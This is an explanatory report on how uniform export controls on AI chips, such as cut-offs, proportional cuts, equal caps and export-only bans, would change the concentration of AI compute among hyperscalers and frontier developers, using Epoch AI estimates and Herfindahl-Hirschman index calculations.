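# How uniform export controls on AI chips affect who can develop frontier AI

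## What a uniform chip control is, and what it could change

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge out of a country. Since 2022 the United States has applied export controls to AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. These controls targeted China and a list of other countries. A uniform control would instead treat every buyer in its scope alike. It might require the same licence from all of them, cut all their purchases by the same percentage, or allow each of them the same quantity.

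A rule that applies equally to all chip buyers can affect them very differently, because some already own far more chips than others. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, most of the world's AI computing power belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). If a government stopped everyone from buying more chips, those companies would still have the ones they own.

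### What AI chips do, and why developers need so many

An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To set them during training, the developer passes text, images or other data through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this many times. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the parameters to answer a request without changing them. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying grids of numbers and adding up the results.

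This kind of arithmetic splits up easily. Multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications, and none of them has to wait for another. An ordinary processor does a few of them at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for computer graphics, has many small cores that work at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia, the leading maker, has also put special units into its data-centre GPUs since 2017, and that the earliest of these units could do all 64 multiplications in one tick of the chip's clock.

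One such chip is still far too slow to train a large model. A training job that takes 10,000 chips 100 days would take a single chip about 2,700 years. One chip also has too little memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes 25 of them. A company with many users needs to run many copies at once, and its researchers also want chips for experiments.

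Better chips don't remove this need. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI work, doubled every 1.43 years, or about 17 months. They also cite estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every 6 to 10 months. At these rates, demand multiplies by between 3.3 and 7.3 in 17 months, while chip speed only doubles. If training runs stay the same length and use the chips equally well, a developer that wants to keep up needs between 1.6 and 3.6 times as many chips after 17 months as at the start. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, face this need continually.

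Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

A developer's stock of compute is what it already has, and its flow is what it adds in a given period. Trade restrictions mostly affect the flow. Officials can stop a shipment, but chips already installed in a data centre keep working unless someone also restricts their use. Lawyers call it grandfathering when a new restriction exempts what people already hold.

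Normally, a stock of chips quickly becomes outdated. If chip speed doubles every 1.43 years, a new chip is about 11 times as fast as its counterpart from five years earlier. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that release prices roughly doubled over such a period, so the new chip still provides five or six times as much speed per dollar. This is one way latecomers catch up. A ban on new purchases for everyone would remove it, because the existing chips would remain the best available.

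### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system and sets out the exporter's task in seven steps. The exporter first checks whether American export rules cover the item, then classifies it on a list of controlled goods by its technical characteristics. Next it checks for general prohibitions, looks up the destination country, and finds out who the buyer is and how the buyer plans to use the item. If these checks show that a licence is required, the exporter looks for an exception to the requirement. If there is none, it applies for a licence. A typical application includes the applicant's identity, the item's classification and specifications, and the quantity, according to the National Law Review, a legal news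 site.

American export controls cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They can also cover a product made abroad if it contains more than a minimal amount of American content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). But an ordinary sale to a data centre in Texas is not an export, so the seller needs no export licence.

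Needing a licence is also different from being unable to get one. Officials review applications under a stated policy. Under a presumption of approval they normally say yes, and under a presumption of denial they normally say no. The Congressional Research Service reports that some lawyers describe a presumption of denial as effectively a ban on exports. Case-by-case review falls between the two. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, subject to conditions. Sellers still needed a licence, but their chance of getting one changed. Officials can therefore treat buyers very differently even when every buyer in the world is subject to the same licence requirement.

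A company can also use chips without receiving any, by renting computing time in someone else's data centre and connecting remotely. BIS used to advise that providing this service fell outside the export rules, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The briefing covers the November 2026 rule with which BIS began to limit such rentals by companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

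### Equal in what respect?

"Uniform" has several meanings that are easy to confuse, and a conclusion that holds for one can fail for another. The meanings differ partly in who falls under the rule.

An export-only control treats every foreign buyer alike and leaves domestic buyers unrestricted. Suppose the United States banned all exports of AI chips, including to allies. Most of the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI) are American, and they could go on filling data centres in the United States. They might well do better, since they could buy chips that would otherwise have gone abroad. From studying such a ban, we could learn about the gap between American and foreign developers, but very little about what happens when the leaders are restricted too.

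The American companies would still be partly subject to the control. US hyperscalers commonly build data centres abroad, as Epoch AI notes, and a chip shipped to one of those sites counts as an export. Whether the control would restrict these shipments depends on its exemptions. For instance, in the five countries that the November 2026 rule newly covers, recipients headquartered in the US need no licence if the reporting conditions are met, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

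The United States could not create a control that binds all buyers, including domestic ones, with export licences alone. It would also need some power over domestic sales, such as a production quota or a permit for large purchases. An export control could bind American buyers if the country that manufactures the chips imposed it. Nvidia's H200, for example, is fabricated in Taiwan. If Taiwan limited its exports of AI chips to every destination, the limit would apply to American companies as it would to other foreign buyers.

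A uniform chip control could impose the same percentage cut on every buyer or the same cap, and the two would affect large and small buyers differently. Suppose a large company plans to buy 100,000 chips this year and a small one plans to buy 10,000. A 50% cut leaves them with 50,000 and 5,000, so the large company still buys ten times as many as the small one. A cap of 10,000 chips per buyer reduces the large company's planned purchases by 90% and leaves the small one's unchanged, so both buy the same number.

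A cut-off reduces everyone's chip purchases to zero. This is about as equal as a rule on new purchases can be, but it leaves existing stocks of chips as unequal as they were on the day the rule began.

Governments have mixed these ideas. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined a worldwide licence requirement with exemptions for allies, ceilings for many individual countries and an identical yearly allowance for each recipient of small orders, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. Whether such a rule is uniform depends on which part of it one means.

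### Concentration of what?

Compute is concentrated when a few holders have most of it. The simplest measure is the share of the largest holder, or of the largest few. Economists also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which takes every holder into account by adding up the squares of their percentage shares. It ranges from near 0, when there are many tiny holders, to 10,000, when one holder has everything.

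Suppose that three firms hold 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that nobody else has any. Their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, so

HHI = 60² + 30² + 10² = 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600.

If the three had equal shares, the HHI would be about 3,333, which is the lowest value that three firms can produce.

The HHI squares shares to give extra weight to the big holders. Because it depends only on shares, it can stay the same even when a firm loses the ability to train a frontier model. If all three firms lose half their compute, their shares stay at 60, 30 and 10, and the HHI stays at 4,600. But suppose training a frontier model takes at least 80,000 H100-equivalents. All three firms could do it before the cut, but afterwards the smallest has only 50,000 and cannot.

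So it matters what is concentrated, which could be at least four things: chip ownership, chip use, model capability or national shares.

Ownership is the easiest to estimate, and it is what Epoch AI tracks, but it can be a poor guide to who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute they train and run their models on. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic chiefly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI credits those chips to the companies that own them. Suppose two cloud companies each own half of all chips, so that the HHI for ownership is 5,000. The HHI for use would be 2,000 if they rented all the chips to five developers in equal shares, and 10,000 if they rented them all to one.

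A cap on chip purchases would fall on the cloud company that owns the chips, which would then decide which of its users get less computing power. The four largest hyperscalers all have their own AI divisions, and also run advertising systems and other products on the same kind of chip. Epoch AI finds it unclear how they divide their compute among cloud customers, internal laboratories and products. A cap meant to treat buyers equally could therefore leave a hyperscaler choosing between its own researchers and a tenant who competes with them. Long rental contracts might protect some tenants for a while, but they would not help a start-up that doesn't have one.

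A chip control affects capability even less directly than it affects shares of compute. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that hardware has driven progress in AI alongside better algorithms and larger datasets, and a developer with good ideas can do more with the same chips. A change in shares of compute may therefore have no effect on who has the best models, or it may push a firm below the minimum that a frontier model requires, as in the example above.

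A country's share of AI chips depends on whether chips are counted by the owner's headquarters or by location. The two counts differ when US companies build data centers abroad or Chinese companies rent chips overseas. National shares can also change independently of companies' shares. For example, an export-only control might raise the American share of world compute without changing how that compute is divided among American companies. Someone who worries about China and someone who worries about the power of three or four companies could disagree about whether that outcome is good, even if they agree on the facts.

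### Does equal treatment preserve unequal holdings?

There is a simple case that a uniform control would help the leading AI developers keep their lead. They already have their chips, and the control restricts the new chips that other firms would need to catch up. The case is especially strong if the control cuts off all new chips but lets firms keep those they have, and stronger still if the rising firms were about to grow faster than the leaders.

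The simple case compares the leaders' position after the control with their position on the day it began, when it should compare it with what would have happened without the control. If the largest companies were about to buy most of next year's chips, as companies with the most money tend to do, a uniform control takes more from them than from anyone else. They keep their lead, but it stops growing. An equal cap goes further, since it may limit only the largest buyers and let smaller ones gain on them every year. Still, a buyer that starts with a very large stock can stay ahead for a long time while everyone adds the same amount.

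Which of these effects is larger depends on the type of control, on how unequal the stocks are to begin with, and on who would have bought the chips without the control. No real case can settle the matter, because no government has ever enforced a worldwide uniform control on AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule came nearest, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the audit office of the US Congress.

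The remaining evidence is indirect. Arms embargoes have cut off both sides of a war when one side already had most of the weapons. This is about the closest historical parallel to cutting off supply when stocks are unequal, though weapons differ from GPUs. The controls on China put many developers of different sizes under the same restriction, but not their American rivals. Chip shortages have affected buyers everywhere at once, but sellers choose whom to supply in a shortage and may serve large customers with ready cash first.

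## Measurements of who holds AI compute

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so it is hard to establish how far ahead the leaders are. Nvidia does not name its largest customers in its regulatory filings, and the hyperscalers report their total investment but not how much of it they spend on AI chips. Epoch AI publishes the most complete public estimates. Its researchers estimate how many chips the makers have sold and how many each owner holds, and separately estimate how much compute the leading developers use.

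### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI derives the counts mostly from the designers' chip revenue and estimated prices. For most figures, the 90% interval extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia reports a lot about its sales, and the least in its Amazon figures.

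Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI credits those chips to them. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI estimates each customer's share by averaging estimates from financial analysts and research firms. For 2024, the average shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue are 21% from Microsoft, 11% from Meta, and 8% each from Amazon and Google.

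Epoch AI then compares these shares with the companies' reported capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, even though AI was presumably the reason that spending was growing. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also allows for discounts, since hyperscalers seem to pay 5 to 10% less than other buyers and so get slightly more chips per dollar.

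Epoch AI estimates how many GPUs CoreWeave, a cloud company that deals mainly in AI chips, has from its electricity capacity. CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. A year later it reported 850 megawatts but no number of GPUs. The chips it added during 2024 needed about 1,470 watts each, counting the rest of the server equipment. Newer chips need more, so the extra 490 megawatts could power about 247,000 GPUs. As a check, Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's 2025 revenue by multiplying the fleet by plausible rental prices. The result was $4.9 billion, close to the actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

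Few of the other figures can be checked this well. The estimates of Oracle's 2024 purchases and of how AMD's chips are divided among owners both rely largely on one research firm, Omdia. Epoch AI has no full breakdown for the owners of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute. These owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the US, and firms that buy chips for their own use. Judging whether a uniform control would help smaller developers requires data on this group.

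Timing causes another error. Chip makers record revenue when they deliver to their direct customer, often a company that assembles servers, so a chip can be counted weeks or months before it is used.

An H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic speed, but running a model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's regularly updated page *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew only 2.6-fold. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore undervalues the newest chips for this kind of work, and so undervalues the holdings of the most recent buyers.

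Rankings are more reliable than the intervals suggest. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, the figures for all of Nvidia's customers are too low, but their order stays the same.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Google had about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost four million of those came from TPUs, which Google designs itself. Meta owned about 2.3 million and CoreWeave about 0.85 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

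These figures put the HHI for ownership between about 1,150 and 1,600, which is what six to nine equal owners would produce. Google's 25% contributes 625 points and Meta's 11.5% contributes 132. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together hold another 34.5%. If their shares are equal, they add about 400 points, for a total of about 1,150. If their shares are as unequal as they can be without any exceeding Google's, the total rises to about 1,470. The smaller owners could add little more than 100.

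The hyperscalers' share of AI compute rose because they bought more than their existing share of new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of compute tripled during 2025. If the hyperscalers began that year with between 63% and 71% of the stock, they must have acquired between 71% and 75% of the compute added that year. A worldwide cut-off at the start of 2025 would therefore have kept their share at or below the level it actually reached.

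This trend may not last. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, whose share of its data-centre revenue had fallen to slightly over half.

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to an analysis of customs records from October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The 72% counts chips by location, while the hyperscalers' 71% counts them by owner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a chip's location does not determine who uses it.

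### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated the compute of the five developers that probably had the most. The estimates cover research, training and inference in December 2025. Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's frontier AI division, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

| Developer | Compute used, median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
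|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 |

The intervals differ in width because the evidence differs for each lab. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and most of SpaceXAI's chips are in two data centres that Epoch AI tracks. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) draws on an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and on reports of Anthropic's cloud bills. DeepMind's compute is the hardest to estimate. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but DeepMind shares the other half with Google's own products, and outsiders can only guess at the proportions.

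OpenAI and DeepMind could well be in the opposite order. The five are fairly close together. OpenAI used less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, while Google owned about six times as much as CoreWeave.

The five medians total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Whether that is less than half of the world's compute depends on how many chips were running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running and the five used 38% of them. If chips take six months, about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. CoreWeave's installation times favour the shorter delay, falling from about three months in early 2025 to weeks by the end of the year. The hyperscalers also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, which might add another 5% of world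 compute to the five's share. Even so, that share seems likely to be below half, though not by a wide margin.

The remaining compute serves smaller developers, scientific work, image and video generation, and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements in a feed. Some of it belongs to the parent companies of frontier developers. Google probably had about four million H100-equivalents in operation, about two and a half times what DeepMind used. If a uniform control stopped everyone from buying new chips, Google could give DeepMind more compute by taking it from cloud customers or its own products. That would be expensive, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable reserve.

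Two of the three largest users of frontier compute barely appear in the ownership figures because they own very little of the compute they use. Renting lets a young company pay for compute as it uses it, without first financing the chips and the buildings that house them. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion.

Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs that it will own rather than rent. Epoch AI understands the plan for 2026 to be one gigawatt, or roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute Anthropic used in December 2025. A cut-off before those deliveries would have left Anthropic dependent on the companies that rent it compute, while a cut-off after them would leave it with a large stock of its own chips.

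### How long a stockpile matters

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so chips less than a year old provided two thirds of the total computing power at the end of the year. A company that kept all its chips but bought no new ones would have lost two thirds of its share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew even faster than the world's, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

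In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the compute added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to two fifths of all the compute Google owned nine months earlier.

If OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers, keep adding compute faster than the world as a whole, the use of compute will become much more concentrated. In what Epoch AI calls a naïve illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Neither rate is likely to hold that long, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But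 on these numbers, a control that froze the two companies' share at 20% would leave them after five years with a quarter of the share they would otherwise have had.

Under a cut-off, the stock of chips stops growing, and future compute depends on how long the existing chips last. Estimates of their lifespan range from two to ten years, partly because people are estimating different things.

Much of the public argument is about accounting. A company spreads the cost of a chip over the years it expects to use it, so a longer assumed life makes its yearly profits look better. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, describes six years as the emerging standard among hyperscalers. Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026) reports second-hand that Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers to five years in February 2025, citing the pace of AI development.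 The investor Michael Burry thinks large technology companies will understate these costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, Fortune (2025) reports. He puts the realistic lifespan at two or three years, while Nvidia defends four to six, according to the news site SpaceDaily.

AI chips usually stop being worth using before they stop working. One expert in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) expects them to work for five to ten years but to be worth using for only three to five. Another, the data scientist David Bader, expects them to be useful for training for 18 to 24 months and then for inference for about five more years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip stops being worth running when its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its inference.

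The shorter estimates of chip life mostly assume that better chips keep arriving and push down the price of inference. Under a worldwide cut-off, no new chips would arrive, so accounting lives would be a poor guide to how long a stockpile lasts, and the chips' physical condition would matter much more. Under a proportional cut or an equal cap, some new chips would still arrive, so old ones would still become obsolete.

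A Meta study cited by SpaceDaily found that AI chips had an annual failure rate of 9%. If that rate held steady, 62% of a stockpile would survive five years without repairs and 47% would survive eight. Other evidence is more favourable. In the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke notes that the American supercomputer Summit ran more than 27,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2018 to 2024, apparently without replacing them wholesale. The head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. Both companies have an interest in making their chips seem durable, but Summit's record suggests that a stockpile could remain useful for more than five years.

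### Models are less concentrated than their inputs

Chip ownership is less concentrated than the supply of parts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computes or collects an HHI for each layer of the supply chain, from finished models to raw minerals. The last column below shows 10,000 divided by the HHI, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI.

| Layer | Basis of the estimate | HHI | Equal firms |
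|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Usage through OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | Revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Market shares, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC's market share, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make all of it. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of it. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration using companies' market shares. Memory and packaging are far above that threshold, while models and cloud services are below it.

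The difference between the first two rows is too small to mean much, because both use rough proxies. OpenRouter passes requests to many different models, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of its activity in July 2026, but China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. So an HHI based on revenue could easily be much higher than 1,149. The cloud figure includes ordinary cloud services, and it leaves out Meta's large holdings because Meta has no cloud business.

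The distance to memory is much safer, since three firms cannot have an HHI below 3,333.

The low figure for models does not show that compute is only a minor obstacle to competition, because usage includes many models that need much less compute than the most capable ones, and developers who own no chips can rent chips. The figure also reflects a market in which supplies are for sale and all competitors depend on the same few memory makers and the same packaging firm.

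These upstream firms are an obvious place to start for a government that wants to restrict everyone. Limiting the output of high-bandwidth memory would affect nearly every buyer of advanced AI chips, American or foreign, without requiring a list of buyers. Companies would still decide who gets the remaining chips. Memory makers would choose which chip designers to supply, then designers would choose which customers to serve, and then cloud companies would choose among their tenants.

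## A model of how equal restrictions change unequal shares

A restriction on everyone's purchases can favour either the leaders or the firms trying to catch them, depending on how many chips each buyer has now, how many it would have bought over the next year, and how many of those purchases the control allows.

### Next year's share

Call a buyer's present stock K, and the flow it would have bought over the next year without a control F. Let d be the fraction of existing chips that owners retire during the year, and c the fraction of planned purchases that the control allows. Next year the buyer has

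(1 − d)K + cF.

With no control, c is 1. Under a cut-off it is 0, and under a proportional cut it lies in between. To get the buyer's share, divide by the same expression for the whole world:

new share = [(1 − d)K + cF] / [(1 − d)K_world + cF_world].

Now write K as the buyer's share of the stock times K_world, and F as its share of planned purchases times F_world. The fraction becomes

new share = w × (share of the stock) + (1 − w) × (share of planned purchases),

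where w = (1 − d)K_world / [(1 − d)K_world + cF_world].

So the new share is a weighted average of the two old ones. The weight w is the part of next year's compute that comes from chips buyers already have. Reducing c makes that part larger, which moves every buyer's new share towards its share of the existing stock.

Suppose nobody retires any chips and, without a control, the world's stock of compute would triple in a year, as it did in 2025. For every 100 units at the start of the year, buyers would add 200. A newcomer that starts with 2% of the stock and plans to make 10% of the new purchases would end the year with 2 + 20 = 22 units out of 300, or 7.3%. If a control cuts every buyer's purchases to a quarter of what they planned, the newcomer ends with 2 + 5 = 7 units out of 150, or 4.7%, and if it stops all purchases, the newcomer stays at 2%.

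A milder control has less effect than one might expect. If everyone's purchases fall by half, the newcomer still reaches 12 units out of 200, or 6%, because the stock is growing so fast that even half of the planned purchases equal the world's existing stock.

The cut also delays the newcomer's growth in share more than it prevents it. If planned purchases stay at 200 units a year and each buyer receives a quarter of its order, the newcomer has 2 + (4 × 5) = 22 units out of 300 after four years. That is 7.3%, the share it would have reached in one year without the control.

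Chip retirement changes these figures very little. At the 9% annual failure rate that a Meta study found, the newcomer would reach 7.5% with no control and 4.8% with purchases cut to a quarter. Under a cut-off, retirement has no effect on shares if everyone loses chips at the same rate, but companies that rent their chips may lose them at a different rate. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites an industry estimate that five years is typical. A tenant would therefore keep most of its compute in the first year of a cut-off, but could lose it when its contracts ended.

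### A proportional cut slows whatever trend exists

Subtracting the old share from the new one gives

change in share = (1 − w) × (share of planned purchases − share of the stock).

A proportional cut affects only the first factor, which is never negative, so the cut can shrink the change in a buyer's share but can't reverse it. Buyers gain or lose less share than they would have without the cut.

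In the newcomer example, a uniform control favors incumbents because the newcomer is the one gaining share. In 2025, however, the hyperscalers were also gaining share. Suppose they had 67% of the world's compute at the start of the year. To reach the 71% that Epoch AI estimates for the end of the year, they must have acquired 73% of the new compute. If all purchases had been cut to a quarter, they would have ended the year at 69%, and if purchases had stopped, they would have stayed at 67%. A proportional cut would therefore have slowed the concentration of ownership that year. If other customers' share of new purchases now exceeds their share of existing compute, as Nvidia's recent results suggest, the same cut would now slow the decline in the hyperscalers' share.

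A real proportional cut would probably be harder on newcomers than this. Officials can't observe what a company would have bought, so they would have to base allowances on something observable, such as last year's purchases. If the newcomer made only 2% of last year's purchases, it gets 2% of this year's allowance and its share stays at 2%, as it would under a cut-off.

The effect on the HHI also depends on who is buying. Concentrated purchases lower the HHI when the smaller firm makes most of them, but the HHI starts to rise again once that firm has more than half the stock. Suppose one firm has 80% of the stock and another has 20%, but the smaller firm is about to make 90% of new purchases. The purchases are more concentrated than the stock, with an HHI of 8,200 against 6,800. If the stock triples, the firms end up with 33% and 67%, and the HHI falls to about 5,560. A cut-off would have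 kept it at 6,800.

Something similar, though much milder, happened among the frontier developers. Epoch AI has estimates for five of them at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, which can be used to calculate what each added and estimate what a control during 2025 would have done. The table treats the five as the whole market.

| Developer | Share at end of 2024 (unchanged by a cut-off) | Share of compute added in 2025 | Share at end of 2025, additions cut to a quarter | Share at end of 2025, no control |
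|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26.3% | 29.1% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 28.6% | 25.0% | 27.0% | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 14.3% | 21.0% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.9% | 16.0% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 13.8% | 8.8% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| HHI | 2,195 | 2,249 | 2,196 | 2,219 |

A cut-off at the start of 2025 would have left the HHI almost unchanged, at about 2,195 instead of 2,219. The estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish these two values. For DeepMind alone, the 90% interval at the end of 2024 runs from 214,000 to 775,000 H100-equivalents. But a cut-off would have mattered a great deal to particular companies, which the HHI does not reflect. Anthropic would have had 14% of the five developers' compute instead of 19%, and SpaceXAI would have had 14% instead of 10%.

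### Caps and export bans on the same buyers

Equal caps and export-only controls let some buyers carry out a larger fraction of their planned purchases than others, so they can reverse a trend as well as slow it. To compare them with the other controls, this example adds competitors for the newcomer. A leader has 40 of the world's 100 units of compute and plans to buy 80 more. Ten middle-sized firms have 5.8 units each and plan to buy 10 more each. The newcomer still has 2 units and plans to buy 20 more. For the export ban, the leader and five of the middle-sized firms are in the exporting country, the other five are abroad, and the newcomer could be in either place.

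| Control | Newcomer's share after a year | Leader's share after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 40% |
| All purchases cut to a quarter | 4.7% | 40% |
| Cut-off | 2.0% | 40% |
| Equal cap of 20 units | 9.2% | 25% |
| Export ban, newcomer at home | 8.8% | 48% |
| Export ban, newcomer abroad | 0.9% | 52% |

Of these controls, only the equal cap reduces the leader's share. It also leaves the newcomer better off than no control does, because the cap equals the amount the newcomer wanted to buy. Whether a cap helps small buyers depends on its level. A tighter cap of 5 units would reduce the newcomer's share to 4.4%, though the leader's would still fall to 28%.

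Suppose each of the five frontier developers could add at most one million H100-equivalents in a year, and all of them added that much. OpenAI would go from 1.74 million to 2.74 million, and SpaceXAI from 0.62 million to 1.62 million. OpenAI would then have 1.7 times as many as SpaceXAI, down from 2.8 times, and the HHI would fall from about 2,219 to about 2,067. Five equal firms would have an HHI of 2,000, so a single year would remove more than two thirds of the excess over that level. If a government instead divided the same five million H100-equivalents in proportion to what each developer added in 2025, the HHI would rise slightly, to about 2,231.

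The cap would constrain some developers much more than others. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would mean adding more than five million H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI, by contrast, might not use its whole allowance. If it added only 500,000 while the others added a million each, the HHI would be about 2,145. If every developer added the same amount, OpenAI would keep its original lead of 1.1 million H100-equivalents over SpaceXAI however long the cap lasted, but that lead would shrink relative to their growing totals. After five years, OpenAI would have 1.2 times as much compute as SpaceXAI.

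Under the export ban, the domestic newcomer ends up with 8.8% of world compute, while a foreign newcomer with the same chips and plans ends up with 0.9%. The domestic newcomer's share rises even though it buys no extra chips, because the ban shrinks the world total. The leader's share rises for the same reason. Both shares would rise more if chip makers sold the undelivered chips at home. With or without the ban, though, the leader has about five and a half times as much compute as the domestic newcomer.

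When one buyer designs its own chips, a uniform control can work much like an export ban in which that buyer is the only domestic company. Google is the clearest case. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Google owned 0.92 million H100-equivalents of its own TPUs and 0.43 million of Nvidia chips. A year later it had 3.73 million of TPUs and 1.23 million of Nvidia chips, so TPUs made up 78% of the capacity it added.

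Suppose a control had cut all chip sales in 2025 to a quarter of their actual level but left companies free to install chips they designed themselves. Google would have ended the year with about 36% of world compute, compared with 25% under no control and about 23% if the cut had also covered its own chips, called TPUs. The 36% figure is somewhat too high because the calculation leaves out Amazon, which also designs chips. Still, Google's share can depend heavily on what counts as a sale. Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom, and a rule that covered those deliveries would remove the advantage.

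### Chips can change hands after a cut-off

In the model, a cut-off freezes every buyer's share. This holds for ownership if owners don't sell their chips to one another, but shares of use can still change because owners can rent out their chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, it pays $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX has since agreed to rent a similar amount of computing capacity to Google from October.

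Deals like this can concentrate compute even if no new chips are made. If 280,000 H100-equivalents moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, the HHI of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025 would rise from about 2,219 to about 2,347, a far larger change than any proportional cut in the table produced.

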